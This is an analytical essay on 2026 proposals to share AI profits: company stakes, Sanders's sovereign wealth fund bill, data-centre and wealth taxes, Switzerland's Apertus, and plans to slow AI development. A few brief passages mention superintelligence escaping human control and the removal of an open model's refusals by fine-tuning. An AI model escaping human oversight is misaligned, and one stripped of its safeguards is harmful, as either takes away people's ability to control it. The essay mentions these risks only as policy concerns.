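In October 2026 Anthropic, which had stayed out of the June plan for a government stake, committed shares to its own fund. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reported that the stake was 5% and that the fund's concerns might include the labour market. Anthropic said the stake will increase as the company grows.

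A rising stake resembles the Windfall Clause, but shares give the fund a claim on profits of any size. On a yearly profit of $100 billion, a fixed 5% stake would entitle the fund to $5 billion, while the Clause would require nothing. With world output at $268 trillion, as in the example above, the Clause would yield more than the stake only once profits passed about $3.4 trillion, and nearly twice as much at $5 trillion.

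Musk urged Anthropic to give the shares directly to the public, then promised one SpaceX share to every American child. Anthropic did not say whether it would do as he asked (Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin, *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans*, 2026). Its seven founders had already pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one of them would make a large gift to Trump Accounts, the federal investment accounts for children (Reuters, *Anthropic founder to make large gift to Trump accounts, Bessent says*, 2026).

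### Self-interest and stricter rules

Critics see the plans as advertising. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, wrote that OpenAI was presenting itself as the responsible guide to superintelligence while it faced growing competition and prepared to sell shares to the public. By proposing how to share the wealth from superintelligence, OpenAI also tells investors that the wealth is coming.

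Other commentators share the suspicion but still take the ideas seriously. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* supports the wealth fund because wide ownership would matter more if most income came from machines. Soribel Feliz, a former technology adviser in the US Senate, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI deserved credit for "putting this on paper".

The companies say they are speaking up because they can see what is coming. Amodei writes that he warns of job losses so that governments and businesses can prepare, and he rejects the popular industry view that AI just needs better marketing. Anthropic says AI companies will have an obligation to share their returns if those become transformative. These beliefs may well be sincere, but acting on them would also be good for business, because an angry public might demand much harsher measures. A policy that benefits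 a company can still be a good one, so the proposals' costs to the companies are better evidence than the companies' motives. Taxes on compute and tokens would cost them a lot, but neither company has campaigned for such a tax at a stated rate.

Some critics told Fortune that OpenAI's ideas were a cover for "regulatory nihilism". An offer of 5% could make Congress less eager to take 50%, and promises about future payments could distract from rules on today's models. This criticism applies less to Anthropic, which asked for a law that would let the government block its own products. Mandatory testing could also protect large companies, which can afford it more easily than new competitors, though the proposed rules would spare most small developers because they would apply only to models above a certain amount of compute.

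### Voluntary promises and late triggers

A company can withdraw a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive. Amodei notes that voluntary frameworks "can be changed and adapted". He counts this as an advantage for safety policies, which may need correcting, but it is a weakness for payments that people depend on. A signed Windfall Clause would be enforceable, and a company can't easily take back shares it has given away. But the donor still decides how much to give and who controls it. Anthropic accepts that voluntary action cannot replace government rules that hold every company to the same standard.

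The plans could also respond too late. Anthropic uses the unemployment rate as its main trigger, but that rate counts people without jobs only if they are looking for work. Suppose AI replaces 10 workers in a labour force of 100 where 5 people are already unemployed. The rate rises from 5% to 15% if all 10 look for new jobs, but only to 5.6% if they all give up, because 5 of the remaining 90 people are then unemployed. In the second case, a tenth of the original labour force has lost their jobs without triggering the second level. Anthropic therefore wants governments to watch wages, labour force participation and the labour share too, but it sets no thresholds for them.

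Even an accurate trigger helps only if a law is ready for it to activate. Anthropic says the existing triggers for extended unemployment benefits "can fire late and unevenly", so Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Making those extensions automatic would solve that problem for the second level. But Anthropic has not chosen the taxes or payments that the third level would need. Unless Congress acts earlier, it would have to design them during the worst unemployment in American history, when workers might have lost much of the bargaining power that helped them win earlier welfare programmes. It could instead pass the taxes in advance, with rates that stay at zero until profits or job losses reach a set level, much as the Windfall Clause charges nothing on the first 0.1%.

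## The case for public ownership with voting rights

Under their own plans, AI companies decide how much to give and whether the public gets a vote. Supporters of public ownership want Congress to settle both by law. Their main proposal is Senator Sanders's bill, which would move half the shares of large AI companies into a public fund. They argue that the companies built their models from other people's work, that shares capture growing wealth better than a tax on profits does, and that votes would give the public a say in what companies build. Only the last argument requires voting shares, and someone who only wants payment for the training data could accept cash.

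### Payment for training data

AI companies train their models on books, articles, pictures, code and online conversations, mostly without asking the people who made them. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders argues in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity", so the public should share in the wealth it produces.

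The idea of a tax paid in shares came from law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz in *Sharing the Algorithm*. They argue that copyright law can't remedy the harm, because licensing schemes would pay each creator very little and AI companies also took things that belong to everyone, such as ordinary people's conversations, faces and voices. Since the whole society was harmed, they write, the remedy should reach everyone. They cite a recent American settlement that gave a 23% stake in Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, to the people it had wronged.

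Bloomberg Law's *Alaska Is a Model for Taxing AI as an Extracted Natural Resource* compares human knowledge to oil, though it proposes a cash tax. According to Thomson Reuters, DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects that Alaska and Norway built their funds on resources their governments already owned or controlled. No government owns human knowledge, and training a model on a book does not use up the book the way pumping uses up oil.

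The legal scholar Ilya Somin thinks the argument would justify seizing almost anything. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), he points out that every house, car and refrigerator also depends on what earlier people discovered. He would leave the matter to copyright lawsuits, which compensate the people whose work a company misused. AI is different in one respect, because the companies copied particular works and now sell products that compete with the people who made them. That is a good reason to pay those people something, but it doesn't explain why the public should get half, since chips and engineers are as essential to a model as data. It also doesn't explain why only Americans should be paid for writing and pictures from all over the world.

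### Shares instead of a tax on profits

Technology companies often lose money for years, as Amazon and Uber did, while their value rises because investors expect profits later. Suppose a company's value grows from $100 billion to $1 trillion over ten years without a profit. The company owes no tax on profits, and owners who keep their shares owe nothing on the gain. A public fund that took half the shares at the start would end the decade with shares worth $500 billion.

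Bearer-Friend and Polcz add that shares give the public a claim on a company's earnings abroad, and that a tax in shares can reach organisations exempt from income tax. The technology magazine Reboot notes that existing owners gain nothing by hiding or delaying profits, because the government's shares rise and fall with theirs. It also notes that the government doesn't need to know what a private company is worth, since it takes 1.5% of the shares whatever their value. Insiders could still cheat the fund by moving value out of the company, for example by selling its technology cheaply to another business they own.

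The fund could not spend any of its $500 billion stake, however, until the company paid dividends or the fund sold or borrowed against its shares. The value of those shares could also fall. Sanders's office says that AI companies, not the federal government, would bear any such losses. The Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares, so it would not lose any money it had put in. But the fund would lose half of whatever the companies lost, and payments to citizens would shrink.

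### A say in what companies build

A company's directors see plans that regulators may learn about only after a product is on sale. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think the public could act before harm occurs if it had its own directors. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026), Wilkins and Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, treat the money as a fairly small part of the case. They point out that voters don't elect OpenAI's board and can't decide whether Google's models put accuracy ahead of keeping people engaged, or whether the next data centres run on gas or wind.

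Their examples are funds and governments that already use such power. Norway's fund votes to limit executives' pay, and the government has told it to push more than 7,000 companies towards net-zero emissions by 2050. In the United States, the Trump administration gained partial control over US Steel and within months made it reopen a plant in Granite City, Illinois. The Norwegian case shows that a fund can use its votes to pursue public goals, but pressing thousands of companies on emissions is very different from deciding what one company may build. US Steel is a closer parallel, and it also shows that whichever party is in government decides what the power is used for.

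### Which companies would pay, and how

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would apply to any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. It covers AI data centres, their chips and other hardware, advanced robotics, and the development or sale of models whose training used at least 10²⁵ calculations. The Treasury would adjust the training threshold every year as training methods improve. Large customers would have to report what they bought and from whom, which would make it harder for a company to hide its receipts.

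The threshold is low enough to cover much of the technology industry. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) lists Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX, and Sanders's estimate of $7 trillion depends on companies like these. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, an essay for the left-wing law and economics blog LPE Project, Bearer-Friend and Polcz write that OpenAI and Anthropic each planned to go public at a valuation of about $1 trillion. Half of each company would together be worth about $1 trillion. Most of the remaining $6 trillion or so would have to come from companies that sell chips, computing and robots, for which the argument about training data is much weaker.

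Each company would make a one-time issue of new shares to the Treasury, enough to give it half of every class. Including every class would weaken founders' control. For example, if a company had 100 ordinary shares with one vote each and 10 founders' shares with ten votes each, the founders' shares would carry half of the 200 votes. Issuing the Treasury another 100 ordinary shares and 10 founders' shares would double the total to 400 votes and leave the founders with a quarter. With exactly half the votes, the public could block any proposal that needs a majority, but it would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass one.

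The fund would also get half of all shares issued later, including those given to staff as pay. Critics expect this rule to discourage investment. A company that underpaid would owe enough shares to give the Treasury 60%.

Sanders chose a much larger stake than the idea's inventors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, had in mind. They wrote in their original article that they did not envision a controlling interest. In GW Today's *How Could Tax Policy Mitigate Harms Caused by Artificial Intelligence?*, Bearer-Friend said that they had never specified a rate and that companies would still owe corporate income tax.

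Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to split within 90 days, and only the AI part would pay. After the split, the AI company could not run, own or finance any other kind of business, or share directors with one. Axios compares this to separating online from offline business in 1998, just before the distinction stopped making sense. If a company sells a word processor with a built-in AI assistant for a single price, somebody would have to decide whether the product counts as AI business.

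The bill also tries to stop companies from avoiding its requirements by moving abroad. If a foreign company took over an American AI company, US tax law would treat the new owner as American when the old shareholders ended up with more than half of it. The same would apply if its managers worked mainly in the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets or income was there. The bill makes an exception for groups that do substantial business in their new home country. These rules would not stop founders from starting their next company abroad.

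### The seven commissioners

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would choose its seven members from lists supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. They would serve five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. They could not own shares in AI companies, and could not work for one in the two years before their term or the five years after it.

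The Senate majority leader would write four of the lists and the Speaker of the House the other three. A party that controlled both chambers would therefore write all seven, although Sanders's office describes them as bipartisan. The two leaders would have to consult senior members of the minority party about five of the seats, but not about the chair or vice-chair.

Apart from the chair and vice-chair, the seats are for people with backgrounds in labour, managing large funds, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. Sanders's section-by-section summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes the AI seat as one for "AI safety expertise", but the bill requires only experience in the "development, deployment, or governance" of AI. An engineer who had built AI products but never worked on safety would qualify.

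The commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill doesn't rank these goals, so if self-driving trucks made roads safer but put drivers out of work, the commissioners would have to decide which goal mattered more. They would appoint as many directors at each company as the fund's shares allowed and publish their votes every quarter.

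Public directors could not use their votes to coordinate competing companies. This restriction partly answers the American Action Forum's fear that such directors would lead rivals to act together. But it could also hinder Sanders's aim of letting the public slow AI down, because a commission that made every leading developer delay a product at the same time might be breaking the law.

### What each person would receive

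If the fund were worth $7 trillion and paid out 5% a year, it would distribute $350 billion annually. Each of roughly 340 million people would receive a little over $1,000 a year, or about $86 a month. Payments would change in proportion to the value of the companies.

| Value of the fund | Yearly payout at 5% | Per person | Family of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.25 trillion (down a quarter) | $262.5 billion | $772 | $3,088 |
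| $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 | $4,118 |
| $70 trillion (up tenfold) | $3.5 trillion | $10,294 | $41,176 |

These are upper limits, because the fund would first deduct its running costs, and Congress could spend some of the money on health care, education or housing instead of paying it out in cash.

A 25% fall in share prices would not be unusual. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that share prices were historically high in August and that earlier booms in canals, railways and internet companies ended in sharp falls. Payments would drop with the market, perhaps while people were losing their jobs in a recession. A tenfold rise would require the companies to be worth $140 trillion, more than the world now produces in a year. That is hard to imagine unless AI were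 doing a large part of the world's work, and even then a person living alone could hardly manage on the resulting payment of $10,294.

Axios asks whether the transfer would take from the same ordinary people it is meant to help, since pension savers own AI shares too. Trammell's estimates of who owns American stock suggest that most people would come out ahead. If AI shares follow the same pattern and Americans own all of them, the poorest half of the population holds 1%. It would lose $70 billion of the $7 trillion, a one-time loss of about $410 a person. The next 40% would lose about $3,090 each. With payments of $1,029 a year, the poorest half would recover its loss within five months and the next 40% within about three years. The richest tenth would bear 93% of the cost. These results depend on the fund paying 5% a year.

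### Paying 5% without selling the votes

Sanders said the money would come from dividends but acknowledged that many AI companies don't make a profit, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. Wilkins and Tucker expect dividends to bring the government only "tens of billions" a year at current valuations. If dividends came to $50 billion, each person would get about $147.

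To pay the fund $350 billion, the companies would have to distribute $700 billion, because private shareholders own the other half and would receive the same dividend per share. That is more than the roughly $600 billion the Congressional Research Service expects to be invested in AI in the United States in 2026. The public's directors could press for higher dividends, but the companies would then have to borrow more or spend less on chips and research.

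The fund could sell shares instead, if the law allowed it. Roll Call and Axios both understand the bill to forbid sales, but it provides only that no payout "shall require" one, which might leave the commission free to sell by choice. In their LPE Project essay, Bearer-Friend and Polcz write that the fund could regularly sell shares without weakening its influence, because its stake would be so large. That would be true for a year or two, but if the fund sold 5% of its remaining shares every year, its stake would fall from 50% to 47.5% after one year, 30% after ten and 18% after twenty. Rising share prices might maintain the fund's dollar value, but it would still lose voting power.

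In their earlier article, the two professors wanted the fund to keep its shares for their voting rights and borrow against them. If it borrowed $350 billion a year at 4%, it would owe about $4.2 trillion after ten years. That would be manageable if the shares had doubled in value. If they were still worth $7 trillion, the debt would equal 60% of the fund's value, and nervous lenders could force it to sell shares.

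The fund would receive shares of every class, so it could sell non-voting shares first, though not all companies have them. The simplest solution would be to pay out only the dividends the fund receives and let the payments grow as the companies become profitable. The public would keep its votes, but Sanders could not promise everyone $1,000 from the start.

### Tax or seizure

The Congressional Research Service addresses the constitutional question in one sentence. It says that companies or their shareholders may challenge the transfer in court, but it doesn't predict who would win. Its earlier guide, *The Federal Taxing Power* (2024), explains that the Supreme Court reads Congress's power to tax broadly but that other parts of the Constitution limit it.

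One of those limits is the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which bans the seizure of property without compensation. Somin believes the bill would violate it. If the courts ruled the transfer a taking, the Treasury would owe shareholders the market value of the shares they lost. The public would then be buying the shares, and most of the financial gain would disappear. Somin argues that calling the transfer a tax would make no difference. The Supreme Court once found a taking when New York made a landlord give up a small piece of roof for a cable box. Somin adds that control is a key part of ownership, and that Sanders openly wants control.

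Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer with a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax that oyster businesses paid in shells. They also argue that issuing new shares dilutes the existing ones without confiscating them. They say the hardest question is whether shares are fungible, meaning interchangeable, like dollar bills. Courts have tended to see a general demand for fungible assets as a tax and a demand for a specific asset as a taking. Investors treat listed shares almost like cash, but no court has ruled on the point. The democratic argument for the bill weakens the legal one, because the more the government wants the shares for their votes, the harder it is to argue that they are just another form of money.

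Opponents could also call the transfer a "direct tax", which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. A state with a tenth of the country's people would have to supply a tenth of the shares even if it had no AI companies, which would make the plan unworkable. To avoid this problem, Sanders calls the transfer an excise tax, which is exempt from the rule. Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that its economic effect would probably be more like that of a property tax.

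### Voluntary deals and future governments

Professors Polcz and Bearer-Friend, in their LPE Project essay *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (2026), call a voluntary 5% stake from OpenAI a mistake. They expect companies to privately offer shares without votes in return for lighter regulation, and they note that this administration or the next could undo the deal. They think a tax would also be better for the companies, because all of them would face the same published terms. As a warning, they cite the government orders that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model abruptly.

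Wilkins and Tucker admit that a government could misuse its shares. A timid government might never vote against management, and a corrupt one might use its board seats to enrich the president's family. They want Congress to supervise the votes as it supervises regulation, and new limits on money in elections. They don't want to wait for a better government. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal agency that invested in businesses during the Depression, began under President Hoover, and Franklin Roosevelt later made it much more ambitious. Somin argues instead that nobody should create a power they would not trust their opponents with. Roosevelt's example can't settle this disagreement, because a later president could just as easily make an institution worse.

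The commission's independence would therefore matter a great deal. Bearer-Friend and Polcz say that Sanders modelled it on the Federal Reserve. But the Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, while the bill gives all seven commissioners five-year terms without staggering them. If they took office together, their terms would end together, and one president could replace them all at once.

### After the 2026 midterms

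The bill, S. 4825, went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, according to PolicySoup's *Impose an excise tax on systemically important AI activity*. It does not appear to have moved since. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Sanders is set to chair the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions, where he can hold hearings on AI and jobs, but tax bills go through the Finance Committee.

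Sanders has said his priority for January is a different bill, which would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. The fund bill will lapse when the current Congress ends that month, so he would have to reintroduce it. President Trump, who favours voluntary stakes, could veto it, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

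## The case for cash taxes and publicly built AI

Senator Sanders's bill would use the same shares to give the public both money and a say over AI. Some people on the left share both aims but would pursue them separately, by taxing AI companies in cash and having public institutions build their own AI. The fullest version of this proposal comes from the data scientist Nathan Sanders (not the senator) and the security expert Bruce Schneier. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) don't reject a public shareholding outright, but they worry that it would make the government think like the companies' other owners. If Nvidia grew from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the value of the fund's stake would double too, so the fund's managers would promote chip sales as eagerly as any private investor.

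They cite Norway, where they say dependence on oil companies has held back climate policy. But Norway also taxes oil profits heavily, so its dependence doesn't come only from owning shares. A government that relied on a tax on AI would face some of the same temptation to protect the industry.

### Citizens as investors

The labour journalist Hamilton Nolan is more worried about how the fund would affect voters. His *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous* lists four things the left fears from AI: extreme inequality, lost jobs, the decline of independent thinking, and superintelligence that escapes human control. Taking half the companies' shares would reduce inequality, but people who expected a dividend would come to see themselves as investors in companies that may earn more by making the other three problems worse. Nolan thinks the plan would be about the best publicity the industry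 could get.

Nolan's evidence is the experience of union pension funds, whose trustees often put returns ahead of their members' politics. But trustees, unlike voters, have a legal duty to do that. A payment of about $1,000 a year might also matter less to a truck driver than the risk of losing their job to a self-driving truck. The effect Nolan fears would be strongest if AI had already taken most jobs and people lived on the dividend.

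Nolan also says that the federal government doesn't need a fund, because it issues its own currency and can vote to send people money. Inflation is the real limit on any payment, even one funded by a tax, but the tax reduces the risk by taking spending power from someone else. He concedes that a dedicated account has a political use. Americans feel they have earned their Social Security, which makes it hard to cut. Ordinary spending funded by a tax on AI would lack that protection.

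His own answer is to regulate AI companies strictly and tax them heavily. Both essays treat the industry's interest in a public stake as a warning sign. Sanders and Schneier suspect that AI billionaires expect to gain more from favourable policies than they would give up in shares.

### Warren's taxes on wealth and data centres

Senator Elizabeth Warren has the most developed tax plan. In *Warren for TIME* (2026), she calls for a wealth tax, higher taxes on corporations and capital gains, and a new tax on the electricity that data centres use. She would spend the money on health care, education, unemployment insurance and a jobs guarantee. She gives no rate for the electricity tax. Other Democrats have proposed similar taxes, and Virginia already has one.

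| Plan | What it taxes | Rate | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren's wealth tax | Household wealth above $50 million | 2% a year, and 3% above $1 billion | Senate bill |
| Warren's data-centre tax | Electricity | None published | Article |
| Representative Salinas's bill | Electricity at data centres above 1 megawatt | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | House bill |
| Senator Wyden's plan | Data centres' revenue | "Low single-digit" percentage | White paper |
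| Virginia's tax | Data centres' electricity | 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour | In force until July 2028 |

The wealth tax would raise by far the most. A person with $2 billion would pay 2% of the $1.95 billion above the first threshold and another 1% of the $1 billion above the second, for a total of $49 million a year. The tax would reach AI founders whose shares have risen sharply but who haven't sold any. The economists Saez and Zucman (2026) told Warren that about 260,000 families would owe the tax and that it would raise $514 billion in the first year and $6.17 trillion over ten years. The first-year revenue would be about 1.5 times the $350 billion a year that Senator Sanders hopes his fund would pay out, and the government would receive it in cash.

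The estimate depends on how much wealth people hide or move. Saez and Zucman assume people would cut their tax bills by 15%, roughly the average from studies of four countries. Nearly all of that average comes from Switzerland, where a 1% tax reduced reported wealth by 23% to 34%. Saez and Zucman distrust the Swiss result because it rests on small differences in tax rates and because Swiss banks don't routinely report people's assets to the tax office. Without it, the average would be about 2%. If Americans responded as strongly as the Swiss, the tax would raise about half as much as predicted. To limit such losses, the *Ultra-Millionaire Tax Act of 2026* (Warren, Jayapal and Boyle, 2026) would require audits of at least 30% of those who owe the tax each year and a 40% tax on wealth above $50 million for anyone who gives up US citizenship.

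The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee in March, according to wtfvote.us' *Ultra-Millionaire Tax Act of 2026* (2026). Both it and Senator Sanders's bill will lapse in January, and opponents could challenge either one in court as a direct tax.

Taxes on electricity are much smaller. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (2026), a 100-megawatt data centre running at full power all year would owe $8.76 million. To raise $350 billion at that rate, data centres would have to use about eight times as much electricity as the United States generates. Salinas's bill would divide the money equally among conservation, housing, toxic clean-up, highways and energy technology, so none of it would go directly to people who lose their jobs.

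Warren wants bigger data centres to pay more, but Virginia's tax does this only up to a limit. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), the state keeps at most $600 million a year and refunds the rest to the operators, so it gains no more revenue from the tax once their combined use reaches about 55 billion kilowatt-hours. Governor Abigail Spanberger approved the tax and days later defended the industry as critical to Virginia's economy, as the Washington Examiner's *Spanberger draws a hard line on data center bans* (2026) reported.

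Senator Ron Wyden, the top Democrat on the Finance Committee, would tax data centres' revenue instead. Many large companies run data centres for their own use, and these have no sales to tax. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) would therefore estimate the largest operators' revenue from their costs plus a profit margin. Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent*, objects that such a tax could exceed a data centre's profit. A revenue tax allows no deduction for costs, so if a data centre takes in $100 and spends $98, a 3% tax turns a $2 profit into a $1 loss.

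Other Democrats favour a token tax. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) names Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and the Michigan state senator Mallory McMorrow, who would spend the money on apprenticeships. Sanders and Schneier think a token tax would have much the same effect as an energy tax. But unlike a token tax, an energy tax falls on training as well as use, rewards companies for saving power, and covers data centres that have nothing to do with AI.

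Republicans are divided. Senator Mike Rounds told Roll Call that a tax would push AI development abroad, while Senator Josh Hawley called the idea "not bad". The Tax Policy Center complains that lawmakers are choosing taxes before deciding what the taxes are for. The possible aims can conflict, because a tax that stops data centres from growing also limits the revenue it can raise for health care.

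Congress may first pass a charge that covers AI's energy costs. *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that in November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to begin debating an energy bill that would make AI companies and data-centre developers pay for the power and grid upgrades they need. Warren voted against the bill, which would also speed up federal approval of large energy and infrastructure projects. The charge would protect other customers from higher electricity bills, but it wouldn't redistribute any of AI's profits.

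### What a public option would be

Sanders and Schneier propose an "AI Public Option" to address control over AI. Public institutions would build and run their own models, and private companies would have to match or beat them to win customers. They borrow the name from proposals for a public health insurer that would compete with private ones. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) gives a more specific version of the idea, in which governments would pay for running and adapting models as well as training them. Anyone could use and modify the resulting models. Universities, national laboratories or other publicly accountable institutions would maintain them, and private companies would make commitments on openness, safety and community control.

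Taxpayers would therefore fund public AI, and public bodies would choose the training data and the rules for how a model behaves. Voters would influence those choices only indirectly, through the governments that fund these bodies. Schneier and Nathan Sanders accept that public bodies can be corrupted too, but argue in *How to build AI for democracy* (2025) that voters can at least remove the people in charge.

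### Switzerland's Apertus

Sanders and Schneier's example of publicly built AI is Apertus, which two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, build with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. They released the first version in September 2025 and Apertus 1.5 in July 2026. It comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The new version can take in images and sound as well as text. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that the team publishes the parameters (also called weights), the training data, the code and a charter of the values it wants the model to follow. The team uses only openly available data and leaves out websites whose owners object, even if their pages had already been copied when they objected.

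Academics lead the project, so they make most of the decisions about training. Anyone may use the model, Apertus, including for profit. Public AI, a non-profit-style service, offers a free chat version without a login, according to its *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). CSCS (2026) reports that the canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate confidential documents on its own computers, and that a news site in Basel uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts.

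Apertus cost very little by the industry's standards. CSCS granted the computing time on its Alps supercomputer, according to *Apertus* (2025), but we can roughly estimate what that time was worth. Xu and colleagues report a training speed of about 5,500 tokens a second per chip. If that was the smaller model's speed, and the larger one trained proportionally more slowly, the two models needed about 8.5 million chip-hours. At $3 an hour, that comes to about $25 million, without salaries, experiments or fine-tuning. Wyden's staff expect the biggest cloud companies to spend roughly $700 billion on data centres in 2026. If five companies split that evenly, each would spend $25 million in a little over an hour and a half. A single training run is a fairer comparison, because most of those data centres will serve customers. Schneier's early essay *On the Need for an AI Public Option* put the cost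 of training a leading model at more than $100 million.

The results are uneven. In a blind test, bilingual reviewers gave the smaller version of Apertus 77 out of 100 for translating German into Sursilvan, a form of Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language. Two other European models scored 3.5 and 0. But on a test of reading scanned documents, the smaller Apertus scored 85%, against 96% for Qwen3-VL, a free Chinese model of the same size. Imanol Schlag, who co-leads the project, told CSCS that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

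### A shared computing programme in the United States

The closest American equivalent, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), gives researchers access to computing power but doesn't train its own model. It began as a pilot in January 2024. The NSF, the federal science agency that runs it, says it has since supported more than 800 research projects. Schneier had earlier called it "a start" towards a public option, in Inside AI Policy's *Leading Public-Interest Technologist Sees National Research Resource as a Potential Foundation* (2023).

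In September 2026 the NSF made the programme a lasting part of its work and chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run a new operations centre. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) puts the award at $35 million over five years, whereas Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* (2025) had reported a plan for $35 million a year. One of those five cloud companies would spend even the higher annual figure in just over two hours. But the award covers only the centre, and federal agencies and more than 25 private partners provide the computers.

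Those partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to GovExec's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026). NAIRR widens access to AI, but it depends partly on the companies that a public option is supposed to put under pressure. It also has no founding law, so a later administration could close it more easily. MeriTalk reports that a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill earlier this year to establish the programme in law.

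### Pressure on prices and standards

A weak public model would do little to lower prices, because AI companies already compete with better free models. Suppose the best private model saves a business $10 on a task and the best free model saves it $7. The business will pay at most $3 more for the private model than it would cost to run the free one. A public model that saves $5 doesn't change that limit. Schneier and Sanders themselves write in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) that free models are only a few months behind the leaders and that the similarity of the best models keeps prices down. A public model would matter more for prices if companies stopped giving their models away, or in markets they neglect, such as Romansh speakers.

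Publicly built AI has a better chance of raising standards. Apertus shows that developers can build a useful model while publishing their data and respecting website owners' objections, so a company can't tell a regulator that this is impossible, though it could still say so about frontier models. A government that buys AI can also demand better terms if it can switch suppliers. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that governments get this leverage by keeping several capable suppliers. Apertus could be one of them for translation, but probably not for the hardest programming or scientific work.

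Critics doubt that a government could close the gap. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The government has no business in AI* predicts that a government model would be obsolete before it was finished and that politicians would choose data-centre sites to please their allies. Lockwood's *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024) argues that advocates are wrong to assume governments could hire and keep leading experts just by paying more. The Apertus team finished a model and updated it within a year, which answers part of this criticism, but it did so by aiming well below the frontier.

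In August, Schneier and Nathan Sanders suggested a faster route to publicly built AI. If investors abandon OpenAI and Anthropic, they want the government to take over the companies, run their research as national laboratories and run their data centres like water or power utilities. Unlike owning half of a profitable company, this would leave no private shareholders to push for growth. The government would inherit a leading model and the people who built it. But Schneier and Sanders also want to cut pay to civil-service levels and let anyone who objects leave, so the new laboratories could lose the staff that Lockwood says governments struggle to keep.

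### Whether to publish the weights

Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders study it closely. Researchers can examine Apertus at each stage of training to see when a behaviour appeared, and a hospital or a canton can check the model without trusting its supplier. But nobody can recall a model once its weights are published. Users must agree to an acceptable-use policy before they download Apertus, and the team can send them updates, but someone who wants to misuse it can break the agreement and train away its refusals.

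Those refusals are already weaker than some competitors'. On a test of harmful requests that include images, the larger Apertus model responded safely 71.5% of the time and the smaller one 62%, compared with 82% for a free Google model. The extra danger is small for now, because anyone looking for help with an attack could download a more capable model.

That would change if a public model caught up with the best private ones. Schneier and Nathan Sanders want a nationalised OpenAI and Anthropic to make the most important models "open" and "transparent". If that included releasing the weights, a public laboratory could give anyone, including criminals and hostile states, a model able to find security flaws or help design a biological weapon. The laboratory could instead keep the weights secret, let approved researchers inspect them and offer the model to the public through a monitored service.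 Citizens would then have to trust the laboratory and those researchers, much as they now have to trust a private company.

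## The case for limiting AI growth and paying out the proceeds

The plans described so far would tax AI, share its ownership or have public bodies build it, but most would let it advance as fast as developers can manage. Some safety advocates think governments must also limit the pace, because nobody yet knows how to keep control of AI that is far more capable than people. A limit could also fund redistribution. If governments cap the number of chips and robots, companies will pay for the right to use them, and the money can go to citizens.

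The most detailed version is "AI 2040: Plan A", a year-by-year scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group. *AI 2040*, which introduces the scenario, presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The group expects superintelligence around 2030 if governments don't act, whereas under the plan it arrives in 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the group puts the chance of something like the plan happening at 5–20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, discussed the plan on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

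### A deal between the United States and China

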